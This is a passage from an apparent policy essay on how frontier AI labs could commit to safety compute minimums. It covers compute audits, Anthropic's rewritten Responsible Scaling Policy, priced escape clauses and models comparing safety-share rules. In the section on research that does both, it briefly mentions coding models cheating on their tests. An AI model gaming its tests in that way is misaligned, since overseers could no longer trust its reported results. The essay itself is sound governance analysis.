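2. The company converts the chip-hours into a single unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else. Work that improves capabilities at all counts as capability work, even if it also makes models safer.
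3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and estimated error. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capability category, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start so many jobs. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. People can't sort that many jobs by hand, so AI has to do most of the sorting and somebody has to check its work.

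Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish if it weren't slowing down.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent that feeds back into training counts as capability work, which brings the capability total to 66 percent. In the matching example of a company that has slowed down, capability research takes 20 percent and customers 51 percent.

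The auditor also has to know that the log is complete. A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for in two weeks. If the log covers only 31.6 million, including idle time, 6 percent is missing. The supplier contracts help because suppliers' bills give the auditor a chip count that doesn't come from the lab.

A small random sample can reveal mislabelled compute. Suppose a tenth of the compute outside the capability category is actually capability work. The chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects comes from that tenth is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent for one report but nearly 100 percent over a year of fortnightly reports. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on reading about it, which is the hard part.

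Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong number has a strong reason to check it. Liability wouldn't stop executives who are willing to lie, or staff who hide work from their own managers.

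### How much error a commitment can bear

Dean and Larsen argue that a company with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic version of these accounts. It could move work to computers outside the accounts or record it under the wrong label. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. That figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result.

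If the error means six percentage points of total compute, it matters much more for some commitments than for others. The last column uses Gan's assumption that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute.

| What the company reports | What might be true | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on capability research | 11% | Research runs 48% faster than it appears to |
| 20% on capability research | 26% | Research runs 14% faster |
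| 5% on safety | Nothing | The minimum may have no effect |
| 15% on safety | 9% | Safety loses two-fifths of its compute |
| 25% on safety | 19% | Safety loses about a quarter |

A drafter should therefore be wary of very small shares. The AI Futures Project's plan would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, and an error of six percentage points would more than double that share.

Safety minimums are probably easier to audit than the table implies. The auditor only has to confirm that the jobs the lab claims as safety research are real, and the lab has good reason to produce the records because it wants credit for the work. A cap on capability research is harder to check because the auditor has to show that the company has no hidden capability work.

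Even perfect compute accounts would not show gains in efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks these gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Compute accounts therefore work best alongside the capability triggers described earlier.

### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the closest thing so far to such accounts, an estimate that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. The estimate covers only the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Business Times reports that the safety share was 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out.

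This figure is safety's share of research compute, so its share of all compute is lower. Customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. If they took that much and research took all the rest, safety had about 4.4 percent of the total, a little under the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests as a starting minimum. It is also less than a fifth of the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and others called for in 2024, although budgets include salaries as well as chips.

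Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. A project that mostly improves safety but also makes the model a bit more capable would presumably count as safety under Anthropic's method and as capability under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule. Two honest companies could therefore publish quite different shares for the same work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method yet, and that some safety research needs skilled people more than chips.

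A single week's figure is also weak evidence of whether a company is keeping a commitment that runs for years. A large training run can push every other share down while it lasts, and a company could choose a week that makes it look good. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, since 6 percent is not a flattering figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded outside evaluators will monitor measurements like this one.

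Those evaluators will have to deal with secrecy. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. A compute audit can largely avoid this problem because the auditor sees every job, while the public sees only the percentages, the error estimate and the auditor's signature.

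### Research that does both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why safety spending is hard to separate from capability spending. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also turned raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Similarly, a method that stops a coding model from cheating on its tests makes the model both more trustworthy and better at coding. Economists would call the capability gain a spillover, and Gan's model assigns it a value.

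A regulator would struggle to separate safety work from capabilities work because the lab knows far more about its own projects. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check publication instead, as described earlier. The minimum would start low enough that it would not be a concern if all of it went to capabilities, and a company could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety groups.

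The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with publication, in which the company keeps its results private and auditors estimate how much it would gain by using the capability insights in its own best models. The larger the gain, the more the regulator would adjust the minimum. This would keep dangerous or valuable findings secret and let researchers use the company's real production code, but it would rely on the auditors' judgment, which publication was meant to avoid. I think publication suits a public minimum better at first, since an outsider can at least see whether a paper exists.

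### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Audits don't help when a company changes the promise openly. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that promise. It commits Anthropic to some measures regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt alone.

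Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

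A trigger becomes less reliable as its consequences get more severe if the party that made the commitment also measures whether the trigger has been reached. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and discussed it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter there recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't back out later. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments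 worthless.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were negative about Anthropic's policy change at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened it to cover any rival that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore prefer an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

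Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promise without the new reports that accompany it. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals with target dates, but it sets the goals and grades itself. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for those goals. Such a promise wouldn't depend on what rivals do, and an auditor could check it.

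Being open about a change is a better defense against the charge of deceit than against the charge of unreliability. Employees who joined because of the old promise, or legislators who relaxed because of it, had already acted before it changed. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a change no later than the day it takes effect, so these people may get no advance notice. The chief executive and an internal safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can't veto changes to the policy. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, it has been able since April to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

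That log also includes the reason for a smaller loosening, the longer interval between tests in the 2024 version. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and disclosed the delay. Its reason for the change was sensible, because the short deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a rule was unwise or merely inconvenient when the same company breaks it, judges it and rewrites it.

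### When rivals count as a reason

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is probably the most likely case.

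The policy faced its first serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but for a drafter they show how much depends on whether a threshold applies to a model or to the company's whole research programme.

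At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. These steps count against the view that Anthropic will do nothing that costs it money. But they don't restore what the old promise offered, because nobody could have relied on the delay beforehand and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

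OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* treats this clause as proof that companies have built the AI race into their own rules. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI attached conditions. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

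| Policy | What allows weaker terms | Who decides | When the original terms return | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | No date | Press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No date | Acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival |
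| Anthropic, 2026 | Any reason the board accepts | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | No date | Publish the new version and list the changes |

All three leave the decision with the company, and none restores the old terms automatically. This is more dangerous when several companies have such clauses. Suppose one lab relaxes its safeguards because a rival is careless. A third lab can then point to the first two, and if the careless rival later improves, the others don't have to restore their safeguards. A competitor clause should therefore name the rival and the missing safeguard, and end when the rival adopts it.

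### What an escape should cost

In the trade treaty model discussed earlier, Rosendorff and Milner show why using an escape clause needs to carry a penalty. Without one, governments will use the clause whenever the rule is inconvenient. But if the penalty is worse for a government than abandoning the treaty, a government under heavy pressure will abandon it. The penalty therefore needs to be large enough to discourage routine use but small enough that using the clause is still better than leaving.

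Suppose that staying in the agreement is worth $300 million to a lab. In nine quarters out of ten, the lab would gain $50 million by neglecting its safety minimum, but in the tenth it would gain $500 million.

| Price of the escape clause | In an ordinary quarter | In a quarter of heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | The lab complies | The lab leaves for good |
| $20 million | The lab uses the clause | The lab uses the clause |
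| $200 million | The lab complies | The lab pays, and complies again next quarter |
| $400 million | The lab complies | The lab leaves for good |

The agreement survives if it includes a clause priced between $50 million and $300 million. Without a clause, it has a 28 percent chance of lasting three years (0.9¹²).

The upper limit is a serious problem for voluntary promises. Anthropic lost trust when it rewrote its promise, but little else, and a company that can leave with so few consequences won't accept a large penalty for using an escape clause. Before a meaningful penalty is possible, someone has to make the consequences of leaving more serious, for example by putting the promise into a law, a licence or a contract with an outside body.

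Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for not following its own published framework, but it may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with the law, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the legal framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally (in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A drafter should check which document a promise is in before relying on it.

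The trade model also assumes that governments can't verify each other's domestic pressures. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), Halac and Yared examine what changes if someone can check the promiser's claimed need at a cost. When that cost is low enough, the best rule lets the promiser act freely within a limit but requires it to request an investigation before going beyond it. If the investigator confirms the need, the promiser may exceed the limit only as far as the situation justifies. When the cost is high, the best rule can be more complicated and may require an investigation only for some requests.

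The example lab from the section on margins shows when an investigation is worthwhile. Its best safety floor was 16.7 percent, and the urgency of its other needs ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At an urgency of 1.5, the ideal safety share is 14.3 percent, so an investigation would let the lab go slightly below the floor, but the benefit is tiny. If a disaster raised the urgency to 6, the ideal share would fall to 4 percent, and letting the lab reach it would be worth about 130 times as much. Escape clauses should therefore be kept for rare, large events, and the margin should handle the rest.

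Neither model includes catastrophe. A lab that pays $200 million to skip its safety research for a quarter hasn't compensated the people it put at risk. For a limit that prevents irreversible harm, such as a ban on very large training runs, I would leave out the competitor escape and allow changes only through the review.

### How the EU suspended its fiscal rules

The EU limits its members' budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP and their public debt to 60 percent. Since 2011 the rules have included a general escape clause for a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. On 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of Europe's economy, the European Commission proposed using the clause for the first time, and finance ministers agreed three days later.

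Opening the clause went about as well as one could hope under Halac and Yared's rule. Governments hadn't caused the pandemic, nobody disputed the downturn, and the decision took days. Closing it was much harder. Ministers had set no end date, and in March 2021 the Commission said it would look mainly at whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. The EU economy reached that level around the end of 2021, but in May 2022 the Commission kept the clause open through 2023, citing a new shock, the war in Ukraine, along with energy prices and disrupted supplies.

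Governments that used the clause also didn't have to make up the extra borrowing later, although they were not allowed to endanger their finances in the medium term. Requiring them to make it up might have been a mistake in 2020, when a government that hesitated to support its economy could have made the recession worse for its neighbours, but that argument was weaker by 2022.

The EU never fully restored the old rules. It adopted new ones in April 2024 and opened deficit proceedings against seven countries that July. The new rules limit a general suspension to one year, and ministers must vote for each extension of up to a year while the downturn lasts. In 2025 the EU let countries spend more on defence under a separate national clause, but capped the extra at 1.5 percent of GDP for four years.

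For an AI lab, a four-year suspension would outlast the whole three-year promise. The EU's experience suggests that verification at the start of a suspension can replace a penalty for using the clause, provided the suspension ends automatically. It doesn't show how a company would behave, because governments face voters and bond markets, and the Commission could at least see their accounts.

### The new auditors and the antitrust problem

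American labs will soon have outside auditors anyway. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

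The order of those dates is awkward, because the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. But it also gives each company a chance to write its compute log, its safety minimum and any use of an escape clause into the audit contract. The contract should give the auditor a fixed term, so that a critical finding can't cost the auditor next year's fee. The accord remains voluntary, so it doesn't solve the problem of easy exit.

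A promise among labs that none will loosen first, which they might prefer, carries the same antitrust risk as a shared trigger. The main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Companies would also have to consider trade secrets, their directors' duties to shareholders, and private lawsuits.

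The same problem affects who can sit on a review panel. If executives from rival labs voted on how much compute each lab could use for capability research, they would be setting one another's output. Independent members pose less legal risk and have less reason to trade favours. A group of labs that wants a common rule should ask the government to impose or approve it, or ask Congress for an exemption.

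### Terms for loosening

These terms would suit the lab with the 15 percent promise. The numbers are illustrative.

1. An outside panel of five decides. Its members may not work for, advise or hold shares in any AI developer. Three votes are enough to tighten the minimum, and four are needed to loosen it. The lab may ask for a change but has no vote.
2. The lab must publish its request 30 days before the vote, with audited compute shares for the past four quarters and the forecast it recorded when it made the promise. If it cites a rival, it must name the rival, the model and the missing safeguard. The panel may keep technical details secret, but it publishes the percentages and its reasons.
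3. If an emergency makes 30 days too long, the panel's chair and the auditor may together approve a lower share at once. Their approval lapses after 30 days unless the full panel confirms it.
4. Any reduction ends after one quarter. The panel may renew it once, on new evidence. After that the minimum returns to 15 percent without a vote, and a claim about a different event has to start again.
5. The lab repays twice the shortfall, counted in percentage points, over the following year. If the share falls to 10 percent for one quarter, the lab owes ten points, or 17.5 percent in each of the next four quarters. It may not release a more capable model during the reduction, which removes much of the reason for citing a rival just to get ahead of it.
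6. The audits and the published accounts continue throughout. If the lab doesn't deliver its accounts within 30 days of the due date, the panel treats the missing compute as a shortfall.
7. The lab's board may replace the whole commitment only after a year's public notice, and the old terms apply until the year is over.

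## Testing the whole rule against different capability paths

A rule's floor, trigger, review and terms for loosening can each look sensible alone but fail together if a dangerous capability arrives a year early. Drafters can look for such failures with little effort by testing the whole rule against several hypothetical scenarios before anyone signs it.

### Four rules and three arrival dates

Suppose a lab's compute starts at 1 and doubles every six months. A dangerous capability will arrive at month 12, 24 or 36, and the lab has to choose its rule without knowing which. It could give safety research a constant 15 percent of its compute. It could start at 5 percent and go to 25 percent at a review in month 24. Or it could start at 5 percent and use a trigger that raises the share to 25 percent six months before the capability arrives. In a fourth case, the lab uses the same trigger but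 its tests miss the warning signs, so the share stays at 5 percent.

In month *t* the lab has 2^(*t*/6) units of compute. If safety gets the share *s*(*t*), the safety compute accumulated by the arrival date *T* is

∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) · 2^(*t*/6) d*t*.

From month *a* to month *b* at a constant share *s*, this comes to 8.66 × *s* × (2^(*b*/6) − 2^(*a*/6)), where 8.66 is 6 / ln 2. One unit is the lab's whole starting stock running for a month. With the trigger and an arrival at month 24, the first 18 months at 5 percent give 8.66 × 0.05 × (8 − 1) = 3.0. The last six months at 25 percent give 8.66 × 0.25 × (16 − 8) = 17.3, so the total is 20.3.

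| Rule | Arrival at month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 15 percent | 3.9 | 19.5 | 81.8 |
| 5 percent, then 25 from a month-24 review | 1.3 | 6.5 | 110.4 |
| 5 percent, then 25 from a trigger six months before arrival | 4.8 | 20.3 | 82.7 |
| The same trigger, missed | 1.3 | 6.5 | 27.3 |

The review rule produces the most safety compute if progress is slow and the capability arrives at month 36, because the lab uses about three quarters of its three-year compute after month 24. If the capability arrives at or before the review, the rule does no better than a missed trigger, and safety research has received only a third of the compute it would have had under the constant share.

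The working trigger beats the constant share by only 0.9 at every arrival date. The last six months before arrival contain half or slightly more of all the compute used up to then, so 5 percent of the early compute and 25 percent of the late compute average slightly over 15 percent. The loss from a missed trigger is far larger than the gain from a working one. With an arrival at month 12, the trigger does better on average only if it fails less than 25 percent of the time. That limit falls to 6 percent at month 24 and to under 2 percent at month 36.

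A trigger is hard to justify by the amount of safety compute it produces. Its advantage is that the lab keeps another ten percent of its compute for other uses until the danger appears, which may not happen during the term.

The trigger's lead is sensitive to small changes in the example. If the trigger takes effect three months before arrival instead of six, its month-24 total falls from 20.3 to 14.6. If compute doubles only once a year, the last six months contain less of the total, so by month 36 the trigger has produced 14.2 units and the constant share 18.2.

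The constant share never does very badly in this example, but safety still gets only 15 percent if evaluators find in the second year that models are more dangerous than anyone expected. One compromise is to raise the minimum share under the trigger rule from 5 percent to 10. That doubles what safety research gets when the trigger fails, to 54.5 units by month 36, but the lab gives up another 5 percent of its compute until the trigger goes off.

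### From compute to risk

Adding up compute treats every unit as equally useful, which it probably isn't. Gan models what safety research learns from its compute and how much that knowledge lowers the risk. The model has four equations:

- d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*)(*xK*)^*ε*
- d*S*/d*t* = *σ* · *y*(*s*)
- *λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*)
- *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The first gives the pace of capability research. *F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 when AI outdoes top experts at virtually everything. *K* is the lab's compute, and *x* is the share of it used for capability research. *φ* is how productive that research is with the current model, and it rises tenfold by the end because better models do better research. The exponent *ε* is one half, hence the square root in the earlier examples.

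The second equation describes how safety knowledge, *S*, accumulates. The factor *y*(*s*) gives the speed of learning at a safety share *s*. Gan sets it to ½ + ½√(*s* / 0.05), so it equals 1 at the usual 5 percent share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, for example what a lab learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth. Putting every chip into safety research makes learning 2.7 times as fast.

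The third equation gives the hazard, *λ*. The term *h* is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability, and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of exposure to *h* but leaves *k* unchanged. Safety knowledge multiplies both by e^(−*S*). With *σ* at 0.086, a month of learning at the usual share reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent, so eight months halve it. *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the last equation converts it into the probability of a catastrophe, *P*.

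The four rules look different when *y*(*s*) replaces raw compute. In this table, one unit is the amount the lab learns in a month with a 5 percent share.

| Rule | Arrival at month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 15 percent | 16.4 | 32.8 | 49.2 |
| Review at month 24 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 43.4 |
| Working trigger | 15.7 | 27.7 | 39.7 |
| Missed trigger | 12.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |

Now the constant share does better at every date, and the review rule no longer has its large lead at month 36. The two causes are diminishing returns and this version's assumption that learning depends on the share, not the amount. The lab therefore learns no more from a 5 percent share in the third year than in the first, although that share buys far more computing. This is implausible for research that needs large experiments. Gan also tests a version in which the compute-using half of learning grows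 with the square root of total compute. In that version, the constant share and the review rule are nearly equal at month 36, with 123 and 121 units.

None of the inputs was measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are the AI Futures Project's example figures. Gan assumed the split of compute and the tenfold speed-up, and chose *σ* so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave 40 percent for a whole system of regulation, so treating it as the effect of a pause is another assumption, which makes safety research look productive. For people who put the starting risk at 25 or 5 percent, every rule gives a much lower risk, but the order of the rules stays the same because every hazard shrinks by the same factor.

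### Spending early

Gan asks how much a lab can lower the risk if customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. At first, all the extra safety compute comes from compute that customers would have used, so capabilities arrive on the same dates under every rule in this table.

| Safety share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75 percent |
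| 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
| 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months, then 5 percent | 52 percent |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5 percent by about month 15 | 51 percent |

The last two rules are front-loaded, meaning they put most of the safety share early. Customers lose as much under them as under the constant share. Knowledge gained early protects against later danger, and three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the last three months. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, because the lab has less of it and its models are weaker. A single planned cut in the share achieves more than four fifths of the extra reduction in danger, so a drafter doesn't need a twelve-step schedule.

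A late trigger does worse here than the constant 14.8 percent share, on both risk and lost services. If a lab stays at 5 percent and goes to 25 percent only for the last six months, the same equations give a risk of about 67 percent, and customers lose about 15 percent of their services.

The AI Futures Project sees front-loading delay as a weakness of constant shares. Front-loading safety spending is different because the compute comes from customers, so it delays nothing. But the case for it depends on early knowledge still being useful when the dangerous models appear. Someone who thinks today's safety research will be mostly irrelevant to those models should want more of the compute saved for later.

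Gan tests that objection in a companion paper that models a 12-month pause in capability research, with the compute going to safety research instead. If early safety knowledge keeps its value, the lab should pause at once, which cuts the risk by 60 percentage points. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the earliest knowledge has lost its value by then, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then cuts the risk by only three percentage points more than starting at once. Starting too early therefore does fairly little harm in the model, though it would presumably do more if knowledge lost its value faster than in the cases Gan tried.

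The length of the dangerous period matters much more than these refinements. When Gan extends it from 18 to 36 months and refits the model to the same starting risk, the front-loaded rule leaves a risk of 25 percent instead of 51. A drafter who tests only different starting dates and assumes the same pace afterwards would miss this effect.

### Customers or capability research

A safety minimum usually leaves open which other use of compute must shrink. Moving a percentage point of compute from customers to safety research doesn't change the development dates. Taking that point from capability research instead delays the end of development by about 0.11 months. In Gan's main scenario, it also removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the point from customers, because safety research has more time before each new capability. But customers wait longer for the best models, and for the chips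 that capability research will free up when it finishes.

Customers are the better source of the extra compute if they can use most of those chips after development ends. The threshold in the main scenario is a customer share of 63.5 percent. The choice also depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start, because taking away one percentage point slows the research less when its share is large. If that starting share is above about 64 percent, the extra compute should come from capability research, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

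Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the extra compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. That is reasonable but not certain, because the compute that didn't serve paying customers also covers free users, internal use and safety work, so the true share for capability research could be below the line.

Much larger safety budgets also favor slowing capability research, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more. If a rule may cut customers' services by up to 69 percent, the best rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a risk of 30 percent, while one that also slows capability research leaves 21 percent.

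Slowing capability research reduces the risk only if safety research is productive enough. If safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value, a small cut in capability research raises the risk by itself, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. Gan calculates that if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research raise the risk by 5.4 points.

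### One fixed rule for thirteen kinds of safety research

A lab has to set its minimum before it knows how safety research works. Gan handles this with minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the risk under the chosen rule and the risk under the best rule the lab could have chosen had it known how safety research works. The method picks the rule whose largest regret across the possibilities is smallest, so the lab doesn't have to estimate how likely each possibility is.

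Gan describes 13 possible safety technologies. In some, the research is less productive than in the main scenario, or its results lose value as models improve. In others, it benefits from having more chips, the danger continues after development ends, or safety work also advances capabilities. In this last case, called spillover, each unit of safety compute also counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The search covers 11,804 constant splits of compute. The best split gives 50 percent to capability research and 14.5 percent to safety, under the 11.5 percent limit on lost services and the assumption that customers can use all the chips that research later frees.

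| Safety technology | Risk under the fixed rule | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Early knowledge loses half its value | 77.1% | 0.0 |
| More chips make safety research more productive | 35.2% | 0.0 |
| Spillover | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| More chips help, with spillover | 36.2% | 5.9 |

Without spillover, the fixed rule has very little regret. At larger limits on lost services, its regret stays below 0.3 points, and it reaches at most 1.1 points when Gan repeats the test with 12 other sets of assumptions. The best constant share is about the same whether safety research works well or badly, so knowing which is true wouldn't help much.

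Spillover adds only 0.6 points to the risk itself. Most of the regret comes from missing a chance to require more safety compute. When safety work also advances capabilities, better models reach customers sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about the spillover would require more safety compute within the same limit. In Gan's test, finding out whether spillover exists reduces the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak doesn't reduce it at all. This is a good argument for having auditors estimate spillover at each review and letting the safety minimum depend on the result.

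A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk, though. If safety research is a quarter as productive as hoped, this rule leaves a 97 percent risk and still gets a perfect regret score, because every other constant rule within the limit is about as bad. The comparison also leaves out front-loaded rules, one of which would do almost seven points better in the main scenario. All 13 technologies share one forecast of full-speed progress, so this part of the test doesn't cover capabilities arriving early.

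The choice of unit can also distort the result. Using the raw compute totals from the four-rule example, the constant share's largest regret is 28.6 units, at month 36, and the review rule's is 13.9, at month 24. Minimax regret would therefore pick the review rule over the constant share, even though the review rule fails when the danger comes early. This happens because compute has grown so much by month 36 that a small percentage loss then is more units than a large percentage loss earlier. Drafters should measure regret in risk if they can, or otherwise as a percentage of the best available result.

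### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

A government may want to promise both that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan works out when the government can keep both promises. In the example, the ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the last model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve it 5.8 times.
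2. With every chip on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. All of them take 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
4. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value, no rule of any kind can keep both promises.

This lower limit is generous because it leaves no compute for building the models. Gan therefore constructs a policy that does build them. For a year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research. Its stock of chips quadruples in that year, so it can then follow its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half and leaving the rest for safety research.

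This policy meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, total risk is 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether another policy would meet both promises.

The loss to customers is extreme, because they get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts it at 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years. That percentage is small only because compute and service quality have grown so much by the last two years. A company with Anthropic's payments to suppliers couldn't survive this without outside money. If a government could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, a milder version would be enough. It would start with 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years.

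Both thresholds depend on the judgments behind the model and on the assumption that early knowledge stays useful. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as models improve, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. The figures 0.57 and 0.69 therefore shouldn't appear in a commitment. A drafter who wants to promise both things still has to state first how unproductive safety research could be, then show that both promises could be kept at that level. Until someone measures that productivity, a government that makes both promises won't know whether it can keep them.

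### Why the theories disagree about fixed rules

Gan's results seem to support a fixed rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm and a regulator learn whether a technology is dangerous both by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because others bear some of the harm or because it captures more of the gains.

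They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and adjusts later maximums as it learns. Below the limit, the firm can do what it likes and pays no tax. For training compute, the cap might be 10²⁵ FLOP this year and rise to 3 × 10²⁵ next year, unless tests find something alarming, in which case it would stay at 10²⁵.

The regulator sets the limit at the point it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the firm has no private knowledge, no policy does better. If the firm does have private knowledge, it can use it only to go slower than the limit, and when a firm that likes risk chooses to slow down, society does at least as well as it would at the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the firm might know or want. The result still holds when waiting also gives more time for safety research.

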